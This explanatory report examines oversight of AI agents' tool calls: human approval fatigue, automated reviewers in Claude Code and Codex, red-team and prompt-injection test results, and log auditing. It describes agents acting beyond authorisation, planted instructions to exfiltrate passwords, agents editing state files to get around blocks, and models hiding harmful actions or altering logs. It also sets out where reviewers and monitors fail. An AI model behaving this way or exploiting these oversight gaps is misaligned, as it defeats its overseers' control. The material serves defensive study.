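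Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make it worse by producing more material than a person can follow and by asking for routine approvals. They connect this with the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an operator gets less practice as a system takes over more of the work and is least prepared to step in when it matters. The paper draws on earlier research to argue its position and doesn't measure how well people review tool calls.

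In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. Although 75.3% felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, only 8.6% noticed the deception. The study didn't measure how often people catch harmful actions at approval prompts, but it shows why a prompt shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

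*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from ordinary work, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents for public projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of proposals in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They commented on individual lines of code 22% less often in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Meanwhile, approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects.

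This could be fatigue, or reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was improving. Yu and colleagues favour fatigue because commenting declined most among the reviewers who became more approving, but they had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out the other explanation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also reports a change in code reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their comments.

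### What could raise the catch rate

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second is less safe than it looks, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one. Suppose the invented shop's supervisor receives 200 requests a day, one of them harmful. If better rules make 150 harmless requests automatic, the harmful one is among 50 instead of 200. But it is hard to choose which requests to make automatic. When people labelled 125 agent actions for the same paper, they agreed only moderately about which were risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement.

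Yan's study suggests that standing permission rules offer limited protection. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They then received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it two times out of three. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the worst requests, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also added some people to this group later without random assignment.

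Better displays have more promising results. Hossain and colleagues compared four:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

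In the invoice example, the last display shows the user's exact instruction to send only totals, followed by a note that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The display doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the 95% credible interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. With either of the two fullest displays, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps. The consequence shown to reviewers also has to be correct, and the monitoring software that would supply it detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

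Carefully reviewing 300 requests a day, at 33 seconds each, would occupy the invented shop's supervisor for about two and three-quarter hours, twice as long as with the short description. The shop therefore needs fewer requests as well as better displays. For a refund, the display should show the amount, earlier refunds on the order, the destination of the money and the courier's record, all taken from the shop's systems. The agent's explanation can appear beside them if the display labels it as the agent's. Li, Dai and colleagues similarly conclude that warnings should interrupt the user and be easy to verify.

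People seem to take approving a plan more seriously than approving a single call. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan is meaningful only if the plan names exact actions and the harness checks later calls against it, as ToolFence does. For example, a plan to refund $65 on order 58213 to the original card and email the customer about it covers two specific calls, while a plan to "resolve the complaint" would authorise almost anything.

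A second approver could help if the two people make different mistakes. If each catches 13.6% of harmful calls independently, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%.

If two approvers each catch 60% of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, together they would catch 84%. The real gain is probably smaller because they see the same display. Each should decide without seeing the other's answer. None of these studies tested pairs of approvers, and a second approver doubles the staff time, so the invented shop should reserve this for rare and serious actions, such as a very large refund.

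Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals by one reviewer. Both ideas are sensible and easy to carry out, but their study didn't test either.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a human oversight rule that applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

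As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and bring the system to a safe stop. The article explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so supervision with a working stop control may be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify each identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

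The article sets no minimum catch rate, and awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Most participants in the deception study felt able to perceive AI risks, but most of them missed the attack. An organisation could train its reviewers about the bias and still find that they block few harmful actions.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices. The invented shop's support agent probably belongs to neither group. If the shop used an agent to screen job applicants,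 the duties would probably apply from December 2027.

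## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

A harness can send a pending tool call to an automated reviewer, a model that decides whether the call may run, instead of asking a person. The harness still holds the call until the reviewer decides, but this usually takes only seconds and costs little, so the harness can send calls that would never justify interrupting a person. The middle permission class then depends less on which tool the agent uses and more on a judgement about each call. The reviewer may approve a command in one session and reject the same command in the next because the two users asked for different things.

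InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, who points out that the AI is now the approver while most governance documents still name a human. An organisation that switches to AI approval should update those documents and record who or what gave each approval. Otherwise, someone reading the log may mistake a model's approval for a person's.

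### Which calls get a review

The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode has the most detailed public record of any automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, many tool calls never reach it. Claude Code first applies deny, ask and allow rules, and a call that matches an ask rule still goes to a person. It then runs read-only actions and edits inside the working folder without review, except for edits to certain protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and requests to start a subagent.

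Anthropic says it skips review of project edits because this saves time and users can check the edits later through version control. Actions that match narrow allow rules also skip the reviewer. This is riskier because a rule may allow an option that its author never thought of. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all shell allow rules in auto mode, so the reviewer checks nearly every shell command, which adds some delay.

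The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no with a single token (a word or piece of a word), under instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. If it does, the model gets the same input again with a new final instruction to reason through the case, and the second answer determines whether the call runs. Most calls pass the first stage, so few go through the second. If the reviewer returns no usable verdict, Claude Code refuses the call.

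### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads. The harness removes all of the agent's explanations and all tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. An agent might write, for example, that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Anthropic also removes tool results because they are the main route for planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to do it. The reviewer sees the upload request but not the file, and nothing in the user's messages supports the request.

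Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other inputs. When the reviewer also received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

A drawback of the chosen design is that the reviewer often can't tell where an argument came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer may not know whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. An organisation can supply some of the missing information with a hook that adds a note to the tool result for the reviewer to read.

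A separate scan checks tool results for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning if it finds any, before the agent reads them. An instruction planted in a tool result therefore succeeds only if it gets past the scan, the agent follows it, and the reviewer approves the resulting call without having seen the instruction.

### Block rules, exceptions and consent

The reviewer's rules are written in ordinary language, and they have a fixed order of precedence:

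| Rule | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard denial | Blocks the call whatever the user says | Sending secrets to an outside service |
| Soft denial | Blocks the call unless an exception or a specific request covers it | Deploying to production |
| Exception | Lifts a soft denial | Installing packages that the project already lists |
| Explicit request | Lifts a remaining soft denial | "Force-push this branch" |

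A force push overwrites the history of a shared code repository. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one, because the request has to describe the exact action. To run a hard-denied action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes until that person lifts the restriction. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

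Administrators can easily weaken the rules by accident. Custom rules replace the built-in list unless the administrator includes a placeholder that keeps the defaults. A company that adds one hard denial without the placeholder loses the built-in denial for data leaks. A developer's personal exception can also override a soft denial set by the company.

This order of precedence assumes that the user has the right to authorise the action. The invented shop can't assume this, for the same reason it couldn't rely on a customer's message under ToolFence. A message such as "refund $65 on order 58213 to my card" describes the exact action, so it would lift a soft denial even if the kettle had arrived in perfect condition.

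### Subagents and repeated blocks

Auto mode checks a subagent's work at three points. Before the subagent starts, the reviewer judges the task the first agent wants to hand over, while it is still clear that the agent, not the user, chose it. While the subagent works, each of its actions follows the same rules as the first agent's. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer goes through its actions and report. If the reviewer finds a problem, the first agent still receives the report with a warning at the top, so this check depends on the first agent heeding the warning.

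When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total during a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks a person for approval. Approving the action resumes auto mode. Users can't change either limit.

Three tries can be enough for a bad action to succeed. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

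1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

Three nearly identical attempts will often get the same verdict, so the real figure is probably lower. Still, the limit mainly keeps an agent from trying indefinitely, and it no longer does that in unattended runs. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. An organisation that leaves agents running overnight should count the blocks itself and stop the run.

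### The March 2026 results

Anthropic published error rates for each stage on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reconsiders only calls that the first stage flagged, so it can release harmless or dangerous calls but can't catch any that the first stage missed. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and 10 dangerous ones. At the rates for real actions, the first stage alone would block 850 harmless calls and about nine dangerous ones. Both stages together would block 40 harmless calls and about eight dangerous ones. The second stage thus avoids 810 needless interruptions but lets through roughly one more dangerous call.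 That tradeoff seems worthwhile for routine programming, but not if the extra call could delete a production database.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for overeager agents, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to spot too.

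In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated related consent as consent to the specific action. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to a force push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The one-time approval records that Vuppala proposes avoid this error because ordinary code compares the approved action with the requested one, but they work only for actions that someone can specify in advance.

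### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. It reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, or calls to outside tools that already need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have meant interrupting users for each of the remaining 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

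In a sample of real requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct blocks, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack. The prompt injection figure drops to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues write that many of those misses weren't serious. The reviewer's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real work.

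The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up. This access lets it check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's reviewer often can't do, but also exposes it to planted text and the agent's own justifications. Anthropic has compared the two designs within its own product, but neither company has published any other test of both on the same set of actions.

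Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three rejections in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a rejected action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can reject it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

### Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Outside firms worked with Anthropic on the later tests of auto mode. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again.

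Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already studied some of these attacks, so the results on a separate set it never had access to are more informative. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

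Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a trade-off in when a reviewer should block a risky change. Blocking the change as the agent writes it stops a lot of work that would never have done harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves only a few chances to catch it. The paper gives no error rates. Apollo sells a monitoring product for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

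In a different test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with Codex Auto-review.

This test doesn't show that auto mode's reviewer is better than OpenAI's. With all of Claude Code's permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which suggests that OpenAI's reviewer and sandbox together stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in the companies'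 browser extensions. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios. Willison found the argument about approval fatigue convincing but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. Less than three weeks later, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

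### Two academic tests

Auto mode did much worse when academics tested it on requests that left important details open. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 prompts about managing software systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

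Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer. When agents couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up task, they often edited the files that record a system's state. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The test dates from April 2026, before the changes that followed Apollo's pilot, and it deliberately concentrated on the reviewer's known weakness in reading consent, so these rates overstate the errors to expect in ordinary work. An organisation should still write an ask rule for edits to project files that control a live system.

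The other test concerns information missing from a command's text. In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard way to delete old build files and rebuild a program. The project's build file defines what "clean" deletes. In one project it deletes only the old build files, but in another it also deletes the source code. A reviewer that receives only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

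The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records the changes. A model then compares a short report of those changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. Its developers tested it on SABER, a public set of risky programming tasks, and on their own tasks, which hide the harm in code the command runs. Each of their own tasks is paired with a harmless version that uses the same command.

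| System | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in hidden-harm tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which share a harness, an agent and a reviewing model. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's usual reviewer, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The results still support the main point that better information helped much more than strictness. When the researchers' own reviewer had no report of a command's effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

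Wu and colleagues built Caper themselves and didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it. Their method also works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. The invented shop can't make a refund to see what happens and then undo it, although it could try a database change on a copy.

### From option to default in seven months

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview for business teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear.

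On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that the change took effect on 14 August. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers at first had to switch it on. In later versions of Claude Code, it became the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

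The published evidence doesn't cover the extension to other apps, since Anthropic notes that its August data is specific to Claude Code. Office work involves more messages to other people and fewer files under version control, so people can undo less of it. Error rates may be similar there, but the March, Apollo and Trajectory Labs results don't show that.

### Should one model guard another?

The best argument for automated reviewers is that people did the same job poorly in Anthropic's tester study. The automated reviewer's performance also didn't change with session length. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent trying to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer has no task to finish.

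The main worry is that the agent and its reviewer may share blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both. If the agent wrongly believes that a database is a test copy, a closely related model may find the same evidence convincing. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude models that review code, acknowledges that language models can favour outputs like their own when evaluating. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer should help, but the commands still come from a related model. None of the tests above measured whether a reviewer model from another company would catch more.

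A flaw in a widely used automated reviewer also affects everyone who relies on it, and an attacker who finds it can reuse it until the company fixes it. Careless people approve bad requests too, but an attacker can't count on any particular person being careless.

A reviewer also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues write that such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks. Anthropic is somewhat more hopeful, since its reviewer judges actions and can block a harmful one even if the agent's reasoning reveals nothing. It regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement, for cases where only the reasoning looks suspicious.

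*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of case studies published by Anthropic, describes some customers who follow the company's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each call by hand. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

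This advice is consistent with the tester study if people review only a few important requests and have time to read them. Following it shouldn't depend on someone remembering to switch modes. An ask rule for production commands triggers a prompt even in auto mode, and a hook that inspects the whole command is even safer. Willison would rather keep harmful tools and sensitive data away from agents, but that rules out much of the work people want agents to do.

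For the invented shop, an automated reviewer is most useful as a check on calls that currently run without one. Suppose a review costs two cents, one refund in 100 is wrong and the reviewer catches 83% of the wrong ones. By the earlier cost rule, review saves more than it costs on any refund above about $2.41, so the shop could check nearly all of its automatic refunds. The shop should still keep its supervisor for refunds of $50 or more, because the 83% comes from programming and nobody has measured how well an automated reviewer judges refunds.

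## Sampled audits of tool calls

The invented shop can measure how well its refund reviewers do by checking calls that have already run. In a sampled audit, an auditor takes part of the log and decides whether the harness should have run each call in it. The auditor can be a model or a member of staff, but not whoever approved the call.

An audit can't stop a call that has already run, but it covers decisions that nobody else checks. Nobody looks at most automatic calls, and some approved calls should have been rejected. Refusals need auditing too, because a needless refusal does no visible damage. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a block by auto mode's reviewer, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The block rate alone is not enough to support that conclusion, and someone would have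 to review a sample of the blocked calls and count the harmless ones.

Checking a task's outcome is a poor substitute for checking the tool calls. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a single pass-or-fail result leaves out the actions that led to it, and that a correct outcome can hide a harmful action. In the invented shop, a ticket might end with the right refund and a satisfied customer even though the agent opened a stranger's record while handling it.

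An auditor usually knows more than the approver did, because by the time of the audit the courier may have found the missing parcel or the customer may have complained. This makes mistakes easier to find, but it also makes the approver look careless for missing facts she never had. The auditor should record separately whether the call was wrong and whether the approver could have known that at the time. If she couldn't, the shop should improve what it shows her.

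### What the log must hold

| Log entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The tool and its full arguments | To see the exact refund or email instead of a summary |
| The rule that decided the call, and its version | To distinguish a bad rule from one that someone has since changed |
| The approver | To distinguish a supervisor's decision from an automated reviewer's |
| What the approver saw | To judge the decision on the information available at the time |
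| Identities | To know which agent made the call, for which customer and with which credential |
| The result | To check whether the money or the message went out |

Auditors can easily overlook what the approver saw. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, an auditor who later opens report.csv will immediately find the raw invoice rows. The original display didn't show those rows, but without a copy of it, she may conclude that the approver ignored them.

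The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging tool use and results in human-readable form, along with the information the tools retrieved and any change to an agent's identity or privileges. In their hypothetical example, several agents handle a payment together, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused an error. In the invented shop, an auditor could reconstruct the whole chain of actions if every log entry, including those of subagents, had the ticket number.

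The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to keep agents' transcripts and traces together with access, proxy and network logs from the surrounding environment. Each agent should also have its own identity, separate from any human user's. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this advice to 20 August 2026 and says formal guidance will replace it.

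The six agencies warn that agents' logs grow very large and that much of the content is repetitive, so they suggest storage methods that save space without losing critical information. The invented shop could store each help article once and log only its version number. Customer records are harder to handle, because a log that includes every result becomes a second copy of customers' private messages. The shop should restrict who can read the log and set a date for deleting old entries.

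### Why the agent must not be able to change the log

The harness should write the log, using an account the agent can't reach, because an agent with write access to the log could erase the evidence of its own wrong calls. The NCSC advises making logs immutable where possible, so that investigators can trust them. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) bases its method on the same condition, assuming that a malicious agent may try to leave a clean-looking trace but can't alter it afterwards.

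Even an unalterable log can mislead, because the agent wrote some of the text in it. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a testing system, HarnessAudit, that takes all its evidence from channels the agents can't manipulate rather than from their own reports. It logs every tool call, resource access, message between components and change of state, and takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run. HarnessAudit uses mock services that the testers fully control, but the invented shop has to rely on its payment provider and mail server for independent records.

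Those outside records can also expose calls that are missing from the log. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, points out that checking recorded debts can't reveal unrecorded ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that would include the missing items. The shop can likewise pick refunds from the payment provider's records and look for each one in the harness's log. A refund with no log entry bypassed the permission check.

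Sometimes the evidence for a selected call has disappeared. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor looks for other evidence if counting the item as wrong would change the conclusion. An auditor at the shop who can't find the text of an email should do the same. If she replaces that email with another, the worst cases may drop out of the sample.

### Random, stratified and flag-triggered samples

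In a simple random sample, every call in the log has the same chance of selection. The share of wrong calls in the sample therefore estimates the share in the whole log, with a margin of error that depends on the sample's size. But most of the sample will be whatever the agent does most often. When Anthropic drew 998,481 random tool calls from its public API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A random sample of 300 calls from the same traffic would contain about two or three of them.

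Sampling calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them, as Anthropic acknowledges. In the invented shop, a ticket with 60 calls would have 60 times as many chances of being selected as a ticket with one. To estimate how many customers experience a wrong action, the shop has to sample tickets and check every call in each. An auditor who reviews whole tickets can also notice a leak that takes several steps, such as a database query followed by an email. Anthropic had to treat each call in isolation in its study.

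A stratified sample divides the log into groups, such as reads, emails and approved calls, and takes a random sample from each. The auditor can estimate the rate in each group and combine the results, weighting each group by its size. The PCAOB's standard says that grouping similar items can reduce the number an auditor has to check. It also says auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, for instance because a single error could be large enough to matter.

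A flag-triggered sample contains only calls that were marked as suspicious, for example by a customer's complaint or a block by the automated reviewer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prioritise high-risk incidents, including those where a guardrail was triggered or a person denied the action. Reviewers will usually find more mistakes in an hour of checking flagged calls than in an hour of checking random ones. They can also work out what share of the flags were justified, but not how common wrong calls are overall, because nobody has checked the unflagged ones.

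*Efficient Auditing* uses a cheaper gate to examine each pending action and flag some for a language model to audit, because having the model audit every event in a trace would cost too much and take too long. The developers improve the gate in rounds, using examples of harmful runs that it missed and harmless runs that it flagged. They compare versions by the shares of harmful and harmless runs flagged and the number of tokens used. To tune a gate on its own traffic, an organisation would need to know which harmful runs the gate had missed, and it can discover those only by sampling calls that the gate let past.

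Dangerous calls may be too rare in real traffic to appear reliably in any sample small enough to audit. Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's reviewer on synthetic dangerous actions because OpenAI's internal traffic under-represents rare dangers. Synthetic cases can show whether a reviewer recognises a given kind of attack, but not how often that attack happens.

### When the sample contains no wrong calls

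Suppose an auditor checks *n* random calls and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of wrong calls is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n.

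When a sample of n tool calls contains no bad calls, the rule of three sets an upper limit of 3/n on the rate of bad calls. The limit is 1% for a clean sample of 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 patients to surgeons who had not seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

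The earlier cost rule used a 1 in 10,000 chance that a call is harmful. The shop would need to check about 30,000 randomly sampled calls, and find none harmful, to show that the chance is no higher than that. Few organisations will have people read that many, so sampling alone can't justify making a tool automatic if one bad call could ruin the business.

The rule assumes that calls are independent. If the agent misunderstands one ticket and makes 20 wrong calls while working on it, those errors share a cause, so 3,000 calls from 100 tickets give the auditor much less information than 3,000 calls from 3,000 tickets. The rule also puts the full 5% chance of error on the upper limit. A two-sided 95% range leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.

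### A range for a small count

When the auditor does find mistakes, she needs a range around the result. Auto mode's miss rate of 17% on overeager actions is a useful example, because it corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. A common method is the Wilson interval, which Anthropic used for the rates at which people interrupt Claude Code. For *x* misses in *n* cases, let *r* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96. The 95% range is

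[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With *r* = 9/52 = 0.173, the middle of the range is (0.173 + 0.037) ÷ 1.074, or about 0.196. The part after the ± sign, divided by 1.074, is about 0.102, so the range runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

Many textbooks use a simpler formula, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), which gives 7% to 28% here. It fails when the count is zero because it gives a range of 0% to 0%, even though a clean sample doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

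Both formulas account only for random sampling error. Neither can correct for any overeager actions missing from Anthropic's set because no one noticed them.

### One week at the invented shop

In one invented week, the support agent makes 100,000 calls that run. The shop divides them into three groups:

| Group | Calls | Checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong calls | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
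| Automatic reads and drafts | 90,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 900 |
| Automatic emails and small refunds | 9,500 | 300 | 3 | 95 | About 32 to 275 |
| Human-approved calls | 500 | 500 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,100 | 7 | 99 | |

For each group, the estimate is the number of calls multiplied by the share of checked calls that were wrong:

90,000 × 0/300 + 9,500 × 3/300 + 500 × 4/500 = 0 + 95 + 4 = 99.

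The estimate of 99 wrong calls for the whole week is less certain than it looks. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the reads and drafts could be wrong, which is about 900 calls, or nine times the estimate. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower that limit to about 90 calls, but at two minutes a call, the checks would take 100 hours instead of 10.

Adding up the top of each range gives 1,179, which is too pessimistic because both samples would have to be unusually lucky in the same week. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns in general terms that combining several limits from the rule of three makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

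Software can do part of the checking with far less work. The log records the customer on each ticket and the record the agent opened, so a short program can compare them for every read. The auditors can then spend their time on calls that need judgement, such as a draft that promises something the shop doesn't offer. If the model, tools and rules stay the same, the shop can also pool its weekly samples, so that 10 clean weeks of 300 calls count as one clean sample of 3,000.

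A simple random sample of 1,100 calls would have included about 990 reads and drafts. If all of them were fine, the limit for that group would have fallen to about 270 wrong calls. But the sample would have included only about 105 emails and small refunds, and five or six approved calls. If 1% of all the emails and small refunds were wrong, the shop would have had about a 35% chance of finding no wrong ones in the sample.

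The emails and small refunds should probably not share a group. The shop's cap of 20 automatic refunds a day allows at most 140 a week, so a sample of 300 calls would include only four or five refunds. An attacker who had found a way to get small refunds could easily go unnoticed. Checking all 140 at two minutes each would take less than five hours.

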